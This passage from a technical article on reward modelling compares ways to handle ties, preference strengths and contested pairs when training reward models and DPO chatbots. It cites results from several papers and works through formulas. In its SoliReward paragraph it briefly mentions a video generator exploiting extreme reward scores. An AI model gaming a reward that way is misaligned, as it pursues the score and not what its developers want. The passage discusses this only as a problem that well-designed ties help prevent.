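| −2, −2, 1, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 2 | Kept as "B is better" |

A study of differently flawed responses most needs pairs like those in the first two rows. In the last row, two of five raters found A better, but the procedure discards them as outliers, so the training data records only the majority's choice from a 3 to 2 split.

This filtering raised kappa from 0.489 to 0.878. Most of the increase, to 0.843, came from keeping only the three closest labels for each pair and removing pairs whose labels were widely spread. The raters themselves did not become more consistent. The 0.878 measures agreement on the 7,118 pairs left after the disagreements were removed, and raters will agree far less on new pairs like A and B.

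There is a good practical case for filtering. Wang and colleagues argue that near-zero averages are low-confidence preferences that may add noise, and that a reward model can't learn anything useful once noise drowns out the signal. They note that 70-billion-parameter models trained on three older datasets, including HH-RLHF, scored no more than 60% on the hardest conversational pairs in RewardBench, where guessing gives 50%. Models of the same size trained on HelpSteer2 scored above 80%. The datasets also differ in their prompts, responses and raters, so this comparison supports careful data collection in general but doesn't isolate the effect of removing contested pairs.

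A reward model trained on the filtered data will still score A and B. It has to extrapolate those scores from pairs such as C and B, and nobody has checked whether they match any rater's view of the trade-off.

### When small-margin pairs help

Removing hard pairs also discards whatever the model could have learned from them. Pang and colleagues studied this in chatbots trained with DPO, using UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 61,000 pairs in which language models scored the responses. In about half the pairs, the winner led by less than one point. When they trained on 5,000 pairs from each of three difficulty levels, the chatbots got steadily worse as the margins shrank.

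DPO may lower the probability of both responses in a pair when the two are very similar, because most of the text that training makes less likely in the rejected response also occurs in the preferred response.

The researchers therefore changed the training method for the hard pairs. Their chatbot trained with DPO on the easy pairs, in order from the widest margin to the narrowest. On the hard pairs, it then trained simply to reproduce the winner, with no penalty on the loser. The results for LLaMA-3-8B on AlpacaEval 2 depended heavily on how many pairs counted as hard:

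| Training | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 10.19% | 3.73% |
| DPO on all pairs | 16.77% | 9.37% |
| Mixed, hardest 10% of pairs as hard | 36.65% | 14.42% |
| Mixed, hardest 25% as hard | 25.47% | 6.48% |
| Mixed, hardest 50% as hard | 2.61% | 3.80% |

The best setting more than doubled the win rate of ordinary DPO. But the same chatbot did worse on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, where it won 16.6% of its comparisons and ordinary DPO won 20.4%. The hard pairs accounted for only part of the gain, and putting the pairs in order helped by itself. When training stopped after the easy pairs, the length-corrected win rate was clearly lower, but the uncorrected rate was not.

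The method is sound when both responses are good and nearly equal, but riskier when they are flawed in different ways. If Response B won by a narrow margin, the chatbot would learn to reproduce all of it, including the credit to Kepler, and nothing in the training would mark the name as a flaw. Margins from model scores don't separate these cases, because two large differences that cancel produce the same margin as one small difference. Before using hard pairs this way, a developer would need to check that the winners are worth copying, or have raters correct them.

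### Do reward models invent differences?

A direct test is to give a reward model several equally good answers to the same prompt. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the successor to RewardBench, includes a set of 102 such prompts, called Ties. One is "Name a color of the rainbow," which has seven correct answers and many wrong ones.

A reward model does well if it puts every correct answer above every wrong one, and if the margin between the correct and wrong answers is larger than the margin between the best-scored and worst-scored correct ones. Two sets of invented scores illustrate the difference:

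| Answer | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Green | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Brown, which is wrong | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Margin between the correct answers | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Margin between the worst correct answer and the wrong one | 2.8 | 0.5 |

Both models rank the answers correctly, but only Reward model 1 passes the test on margins. A chatbot trained with Reward model 2 would gain four times as much reward from switching green to red as from switching brown to green, so it would learn to always say "red".

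Scores on the Ties set, out of 100, vary widely. The published leaders in 2025 ranged from 67.2 to 90.6. Malik and colleagues also trained reward models of their own with the Bradley-Terry formula, and size made a large difference. In 2026, *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) reported results for much smaller models trained in the standard way:

| Reward model | Ties | Average over all six parts |
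|---|---|---|
| LMUnit, based on Llama 3.1 70B, a model that judges by written criteria | 90.6 | 80.5 |
| Malik and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 88.3 | 76.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| Malik and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 76.4 | 72.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a rater | 67.2 | 75.4 |
| Standard reward model, Qwen3-1.7B | 6.1 | 28.7 |
| Standard reward model, Qwen3-0.6B | 5.5 | 22.4 |

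The two smallest models did poorly on everything, so their Ties scores partly reflect trouble recognizing correct answers. The training method proposed in the same 2026 paper raised their average but left their Ties scores at 5.9 and 4.1. Among the stronger models, a high average doesn't guarantee a high Ties score. The Skywork model leads the benchmark overall but is about nine points behind LMUnit on Ties.

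Training settings also affect the Ties score. When Malik and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with a high learning rate, each extra pass through the data lowered its Ties score, from 40.3 to 35.8 to 31.1. Memorizing arbitrary picks would produce this pattern, but the model's average over the whole benchmark fell too. At a lower learning rate, extra passes raised the Ties score from 45.5 to 50.2.

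The Ties subset is easy to leave out of an evaluation because its prompts have several correct answers, while those in the rest of the benchmark have one. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) excludes it because it doesn't fit the test format, keeping 1,763 of the 1,865 cases. Malik and colleagues found that Ties scores were less closely related to how well a reward model picked among a chatbot's answers on other tests, but those tests didn't measure the skill that Ties tests.

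In RewardBench 2, Ties covers only answers of equal quality. The benchmark doesn't test differently flawed pairs, which its designers deliberately avoided. In the part on following precise instructions, they worried that nobody could say whether a poor response that obeys a constraint is better than a good one that ignores it. They therefore took all four responses to each prompt from the same model, to keep their general quality similar, and dropped constraints that forced a large trade-off. A reward model could score 100 on the benchmark and still put an arbitrary gap between its scores for Responses A and B.

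## Fitting a reward model to ties and preference strengths

The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss requires a winner for every pair and gives slight and strong preferences the same weight, so it can't make full use of labels that include ties or preference strengths. Developers can either use a formula that predicts ties or keep the Bradley-Terry formula and change the labels or the loss.

### Two formulas with room for a tie

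Two formulas from statistics are in common use. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper published one in 1967, and Roger Davidson published the other in 1970. Let a = exp(rA) and b = exp(rB), so that the Bradley-Terry probability that A wins is a / (a + b). The Rao-Kupper model is

P(A wins) = a / (a + vb)

P(tie) = (v² − 1)ab / ((a + vb)(va + b))

and the Davidson model is

P(A wins) = a / (a + b + v√(ab))

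P(tie) = v√(ab) / (a + b + v√(ab))

Swapping a and b in the formula for the probability that A wins gives the probability that B wins. The number v sets how readily raters call ties. When two responses have equal scores, Rao-Kupper predicts a tie with probability (v − 1) / (v + 1) and Davidson with probability v / (v + 2), so Rao-Kupper with v = 2 and Davidson with v = 1 both predict a tie a third of the time. Rao-Kupper with v = 1 and Davidson with v = 0 give ties zero probability and reduce to the Bradley-Terry model.

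For a reward gap of 1 in A's favor, the predictions are:

| Model | A wins | Tie | B wins | Wins for A per win for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.73 | None | 0.27 | 2.7 |
| Rao-Kupper, v = 2 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 3.7 |
| Rao-Kupper, v = 3 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 4.4 |
| Davidson, v = 1 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 2.7 |
| Davidson, v = 2 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 2.7 |

Only Davidson's model keeps the ratio of wins to losses fixed as v changes. Davidson required this, and also required the probability of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. Rao and Kupper assumed that a rater perceives the gap with some error and names a winner only if the perceived difference exceeds a threshold, ln v. The probability that A wins is then σ(gap − ln v), the Bradley-Terry curve shifted by the threshold. Raising the threshold removes a larger share of the weaker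 response's wins, so the stronger response's ratio of wins to losses grows.

To train a reward model with either formula, the developer uses labels of "A", "B" or "tie" and takes the negative logarithm of the label's predicted probability as the error. Under Rao-Kupper with v = 2, the error for a tie label rises from 1.10 at a score gap of 0 to 2.71 at a gap of 3, so training on a tie pulls the scores together. Under Davidson with v = 1, the error rises only from 1.10 to 1.74 over the same range, so the pull is weaker. A win label pushes the scores apart in both models.

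### Counting a tie as half a win

A simpler method keeps the Bradley-Terry model and replaces the winner with a number z between 0 and 1, called a soft label. A win for A is 1, a win for B is 0 and a tie is 0.5. With g as the reward gap rA − rB, the error is

−z × log σ(g) − (1 − z) × log σ(−g)

The loss is lowest when the reward gap g equals log(z / (1 − z)), where z is the label. The same formula gives the gap from a split vote. A tie pulls the gap toward 0, and a label of 0.75 pulls it toward 1.10. A label of 0.5 has the same average effect as choosing "A" or "B" by coin toss, but without the noise.

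When v = 2, Davidson's model fits the same ranking as soft labels, but its gaps are twice as wide. Its denominator is then (√a + √b)², so the probability that A wins is σ(g/2)² and the probability of a tie is 2 × σ(g/2) × σ(−g/2). Apart from a constant, the error is therefore twice the soft-label error with the gap halved.

The methods differ in the size of the gap they learn. Suppose again that 30% of raters choose A, 20% choose B and half call a tie. With v set so that equal responses tie half the time, the best-fitting gaps are:

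| Treatment of ties | Gap in A's favor |
|---|---|
| Drop them | 0.41 |
| Count each as 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Rao-Kupper, v = 3 | 0.27 |
| Davidson, v = 2 | 0.40 |

Davidson gives almost the same gap as dropping the ties because it preserves the ratio of 30 to 20. If the developer wants the gap to shrink when many raters see no difference, soft labels or Rao-Kupper work better.

In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) calculated how much a forced choice shrinks the estimated reward gap between two responses if raters follow the Rao-Kupper model and toss a coin on ties. When the tie parameter v is 2, a true gap of 1 becomes 0.90. When v is 5, it becomes 0.58. The order of the responses doesn't change, and the shrinkage can never exceed ln((1 + v²) / 2v), which is 0.96 for v = 5. Soft labels produce the same shrinkage because they match coin tosses on average. The result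 is less useful when raters settle hard pairs by a habit such as picking the longer response.

### How many ties help

Liu, Pan and colleagues, who proposed the 75% wording for "slightly better", compared soft labels with different numbers of levels. A large reward model stood in for the public by estimating what share of people would prefer each response. The researchers then drew labels that matched this share on average. If the share was 80%, for example, a labeler with a tie option would choose "better" 60% of the time and "same" 40% of the time. They trained two small models on the labels and tested them on RewardBench:

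| Possible labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Winner only | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Winner or tie | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| The exact share | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding a tie option. On new pairs from the training source, all the differences were under a point. The researchers also prove that finer labels can only reduce the risk of fitting noise, as long as every scale gives the right share on average. Their simulated labelers met that condition by design, but human raters violate it when they press "tie" to avoid work.

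In a second experiment, Liu, Pan and colleagues kept the number of pairs at 32,768 and varied the share of ties:

| Share of ties | Llama, same source | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, same source | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.2% | 76.6% | 93.6% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 93.4% | 76.7% | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 93.4% | 75.5% | 95.3% | 82.8% |
| 75% | 92.7% | 77.5% | 95.2% | 82.4% |
| 100% | 34.3% | 44.2% | 48.1% | 49.3% |

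If every training pair is a tie, a reward model can fit all the labels by giving every response the same score, and its accuracy collapses. At lower proportions of ties, the RewardBench results follow no steady trend. For Llama trained without ties, the standard deviation across runs was 1.8 points, larger than most of the differences between tie proportions. Making ties a quarter to a half of the training pairs looks harmless, and possibly slightly helpful.

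Ties had a clearer effect on the size of the gaps. The error between Gemma's predictions and the estimated shares was 6.48 without ties and 0.60 with 25% ties. Predicting 50% for every pair would give 0.69. Without ties, the model chose the right winner but was far too confident. For a chatbot whose training depends on the size of the gap, this may matter more than a percentage point of accuracy.

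Liu, Pan and colleagues argue against Rao-Kupper for reward models because it adds a parameter to tune, and because a reward model has to rank responses, not forecast ties. A version with five levels would need still more parameters. This is a good argument for starting with soft labels, since they fit the same ranking as one of Davidson's models. *RENEW (2026)*, which trains models to predict how simulated environments change, found little difference even between dropping ties and labeling them 0.5. Including ties helped in some tests and hurt in others, mostly within the margin of error. However, its ties were exact, because a program had found the two candidates equally accurate.

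### Training a chatbot on ties directly

Ordinary DPO cannot represent a tie. If the developer labels one of two equal responses the winner, every update increases the model's preference for it, even when the reward gap between the two is already 0.

Several teams changed this in 2024. In DPO, the gap d is β times the difference between two logarithms, each measuring how much more likely a response is under the chatbot than under the starting model. Putting d into the Rao-Kupper formula gives these errors:

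for a win: −log σ(d − ln v)

for a tie: −log[(v² − 1) × σ(d − ln v) × σ(−d − ln v)]

The Davidson version uses the Davidson model's probabilities in the same way. A tie label now has no effect when the two responses' rewards are equal, and otherwise pulls the rewards closer together.

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested both versions on translation and summarization. For each sentence, a model wrote 32 translations, and an automatic measure scored them against a reference. The best and worst translations became a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores became a tie. For summaries of Reddit posts, the researchers trained a model with DPO, then treated the pair with the smallest gap for each post as the tie. They set v so that equal responses would tie half the time.

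Adding the ties to ordinary DPO made the translations and summaries worse. The tie-aware versions avoided this drop in quality and performed about as well as DPO trained on clear pairs alone, while staying closer to the starting model. Training on ties should have this effect, because a gap of 0 leaves the relative probability of the two responses unchanged from the starting model. The experiments therefore show that including ties can be safe, but not that it raises the best achievable quality.

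The researchers also checked whether the models could tell clear pairs from ties among 7,960 new translation pairs, half of each kind. With β = 0.1 and the Rao-Kupper model as the classifier, the results were:

| Training | Clear pairs recognized | Ties recognized | Standard deviation of the gap on ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 87.1% | 33.1% | 13.2 |
| DPO, clear pairs and ties | 72.0% | 62.1% | 4.8 |
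| Rao-Kupper version, clear pairs and ties | 74.5% | 71.7% | 1.3 |

The average gap on ties was close to 0 in every row. Under DPO trained on clear pairs, this was because very large gaps in both directions canceled out, so the model predicted a winner with near certainty in pairs that had no real winner.

Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *TODO*, used Rao-Kupper with v of about 1.65 on sets of 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs, of which 0% to 30% were ties. They also tested the method on human votes from Chatbot Arena. The table shows how often Mistral-7B gave the preferred response the higher score:

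| Method | UltraFeedback, no ties | UltraFeedback, 20% ties | Chatbot Arena, no ties | Chatbot Arena, 17% ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 76.40% | 75.00% | 77.47% | 76.33% |
| Tie-aware version | 77.20% | 76.40% | 76.80% | 78.47% |

On UltraFeedback, ties lowered the accuracy of both methods, but less for the tie-aware version. On the human votes, ties helped the tie-aware version. Most of these differences are small relative to the standard error, which is about one point for the 1,500 pairs in the UltraFeedback test set.

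Some of the benefit appeared even without ties in the training data. Across six tests of knowledge and reasoning, Mistral-7B averaged 66.24 after DPO on pairs with a winner and 71.02 after the tie-aware version on the same pairs. For these pairs, the tie-aware loss differs from DPO's only by a shift of ln v, which pushes the model toward a wider gap between winner and loser. Llama 3-8B gained only 0.28 points.

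Where ties come from matters when two responses have different flaws. In UltraFeedback, a tie means that two responses got the same weighted score for qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness, and no rater called them a tie. Responses A and B both total 3.8 when accuracy has a weight of 0.6, so a procedure like this would label them equal.

Liu, Ge and Zhu asked two large open models whether the responses in HH-RLHF pairs were equally good. Of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama 3 70B labeled 847 as ties and Qwen2 72B labeled 3,553. A chatbot trained with the tie-aware loss beat one trained with DPO more often as the share of ties grew, and most clearly when the data contained only ties. The ties-only comparison is a weak test, since DPO was then training on preferences that may have been mostly arbitrary. The result was also weaker when Qwen supplied the ties.

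Later work applies the method to other tasks. *Reward Lightning* (2026) trains a reward model for video using Rao-Kupper with v = 5, a value at which equally good videos are predicted to tie two-thirds of the time. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) runs a tournament among a model's moral arguments, scores them with Rao-Kupper, and uses the scores as rewards. It pulls all scores toward a neutral baseline, because an argument that never lost would otherwise get an infinite score.

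*SoliReward* (2025) creates ties by pairing good videos with each other. These ties stop the reward model from giving a few good videos extreme scores, which a video generator could learn to exploit. According to the paper, wrongly made ties reduce the reward model's ability to tell good from bad. That mistake is easy to make when two responses are good in different ways.

### Using the strength of a preference

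Strength labels carry a number m, such as 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". Two losses use it:

margin: −log σ(gap − m)

scaled: −m × log σ(gap)

The gap is the winner's score minus the loser's. The margin loss, which Meta used for Llama 2, is the Rao-Kupper loss for a win with ln v replaced by m. A strong preference therefore sets a higher threshold for the gap. The scaled loss has the same effect as copying a "much better" pair three times. The table shows how strongly one label pushes the scores further apart. For the ordinary loss, the push is 0.27 at a gap of 1 and 0.05 at a gap of 3, whatever the label.

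| Label | Margin, gap of 1 | Margin, gap of 3 | Scaled, gap of 1 | Scaled, gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Better | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| Much better | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.14 |

For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from scratch with each loss and tested it on RewardBench:

| Loss | All categories | Hard conversational pairs | Safety | Reasoning |
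|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 91.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |

The scaled loss did best overall and on the hard pairs. When the researchers started from a model already trained to predict helpfulness scores, the results were 92.7, 93.0 and 93.7, so the scaled loss led again, by about a point over the regular one. The advantage barely carried over to chatbots, which scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena-Hard after DPO with the three losses, with margins of error of about 3 points. In all of this training, the researchers left out pairs whose average preference rounded to zero, so the comparison doesn't show which loss is best when raters conflict.

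On a differently flawed pair, the choice of loss can decide the winner. Suppose two raters find Response B slightly better because it answers everything, while a third finds Response A much better because it contains no error. If the developer keeps all three labels, the best-fitting gaps are:

| Loss | Result |
|---|---|
| Regular | B leads by 0.69 |
| Margin | B leads by 1.03 |
| Scaled | A leads by 0.41 |

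The scaled loss counts the third rater's label three times, against two labels for B. Under the margin loss, no label's influence on the fit can exceed 1, so one strong objection can't outweigh two mild preferences. Neither loss is wrong, but the scaled loss assumes that one rater's "much better" is worth three of another's "slightly better", which is a strong assumption when raters use the words differently.

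### What a tie means for A, A+ and B

Every tie method above treats a tie as evidence that two scores are nearly equal. That inference is correct for two copies of Response B that differ only in the order of a few words, but the small-improvement test shows why it fails for an incomparable pair.

Suppose 100 informed raters compare Response A, the bare list of planets, with A+, the same list in a clear sentence. Ninety prefer A+ and ten prefer A for its brevity. All 100 call A against B a tie, and all 100 call A+ against B a tie. The two ties require A, A+ and B to have the same score, but the first comparison requires A+ to score above A. With equal numbers of labels for each pair, the best compromise puts B halfway between them:

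| Pair | Raters' labels | Soft labels predict | Davidson, v = 2, predicts | Rao-Kupper, v = 3, predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+ against A | A+ 90%, A 10% | A+ 76%, A 24% | A+ 58%, tie 36%, A 6% | A+ 59%, tie 34%, A 7% |
| A+ against B | Tie 100% | A+ 64%, B 36% | A+ 41%, tie 46%, B 13% | A+ 41%, tie 45%, B 14% |
| B against A | Tie 100% | B 64%, A 36% | B 41%, tie 46%, A 13% | B 41%, tie 45%, A 14% |

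The fitted scores rank A+ above B and B above A, although no rater preferred either response in those pairs. They also understate the one preference raters reported. More labels in the same proportions would not change the scores, and more labels for one pair would only shift the error among the pairs.

With soft labels, the invented ranking puts A+'s score 0.58 above B's. If β is 0.1 and the starting model is equally likely to give either response, the trained chatbot will favor A+ over B by more than 300 to 1. A developer who collected ties to avoid taking sides would end up with a chatbot that almost always omits the astronomer and the ice.

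Raters who prefer A+ to B, at least slightly, would not produce this conflict. It arises only when raters use a tie to mean something other than equality.

### Better ways to handle incomparable pairs

One remedy is to let v vary between pairs. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) found that a single tie parameter can't capture how often different pairs of chatbots tie, so it gives each pair its own. Doing the same for pairs of responses would allow a small v for A+ against A and a large v for both comparisons with B. If v is 20 in Davidson's model, a gap of 1.1 still produces a tie 90% of the time, and a tie label pulls the scores together only a fifth as strongly as with v = 2. The labels for A, A+ and B would then be consistent with one another.

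The parameter has to depend on the pair, though. The model in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) estimates a tie parameter for each prompt, which helps show which questions tend to produce ties. But all three comparisons here come from the same prompt and would share one value, so the conflict would remain. The same paper handles "both are bad" votes by comparing each chatbot with an imaginary bad one whose score is fixed at zero, much like Rho and Lee's outside option.

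Even with a separate v for each pair, a reward model would have to predict v for new responses from their text, and a large v could mean that the pair is incomparable or only that raters can't see which response is better. The chatbot's training also uses only the scores, so B would still have to be placed above or below A. The developer would have to use v as well, for example by sending pairs with a large v to people who can set a priority.

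Another remedy is to train a separate score for each attribute. A and A+ would then tie on accuracy, because both are fully correct, and A+ would win on clarity. B would win on completeness and lose on accuracy. A tie on a single attribute usually does mean equality, so soft labels or Davidson's model can be used as intended. The reward model would preserve the conflict between A and B instead of averaging it away, and the developer could set or change the attribute weights without collecting new labels. However, this approach requires more labeling initially.

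Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *EditReward*, took a step in this direction for image editing. Trained annotators scored each edited image from 1 to 4 for following the instruction and for visual quality, and the reward model predicts both scores and the uncertainty of each. The researchers noticed that images tied overall often had opposite strengths. When one image followed the instruction better and the other had better visual quality, they replaced the tie with two training examples, each naming a different image as the winner.

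This step adds less than it seems to. The training loss compares combined scores, and neither example is labeled with the attribute that made its winner better. The two errors add up to −log P − log(1 − P), exactly twice the error of a soft label of 0.5. To use the conflict, the loss would have to compare the images on each attribute separately. Wu, Jiang and colleagues report smoother training and steadier gains from the split ties, but a plain tie label of 0.5 should have much the same effect.

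Their tests of separate scores are more encouraging but still inconclusive. On GenAI-Bench, a test of agreement with human preferences, separate prediction layers for the two attributes reached 63.97% accuracy when the model averaged the scores, against 60.17% for a shared layer. But adding the scores instead of averaging them gave 59.63%, even though a sum and an average always rank two images the same way. A difference of about four points can therefore come from the details of training. On their own benchmark, separate and shared layers did equally well with averaging.

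The simplest remedy is to leave incomparable pairs out. If the developer drops the two comparisons with B, the remaining labels give A+ a lead of log(0.9 / 0.1), or 2.20, over A, which matches what raters said. Pairs with Response C still teach the model that a complete and correct answer beats all three. Leaving pairs out avoids training on a false claim of equality, but it doesn't make the model neutral between A and B, because their relative scores then depend on how the model generalizes from other pairs.

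Dropping every tie would also discard those that mean equality, which improved the size of the gaps in Liu, Pan and colleagues' experiments. A developer who collects reason codes can keep the "equal" pairs with a label of 0.5 and remove only the "conflicting" ones. If many prompts produce conflicting pairs, the extra labeling time is better spent on separate attributes for those prompts.
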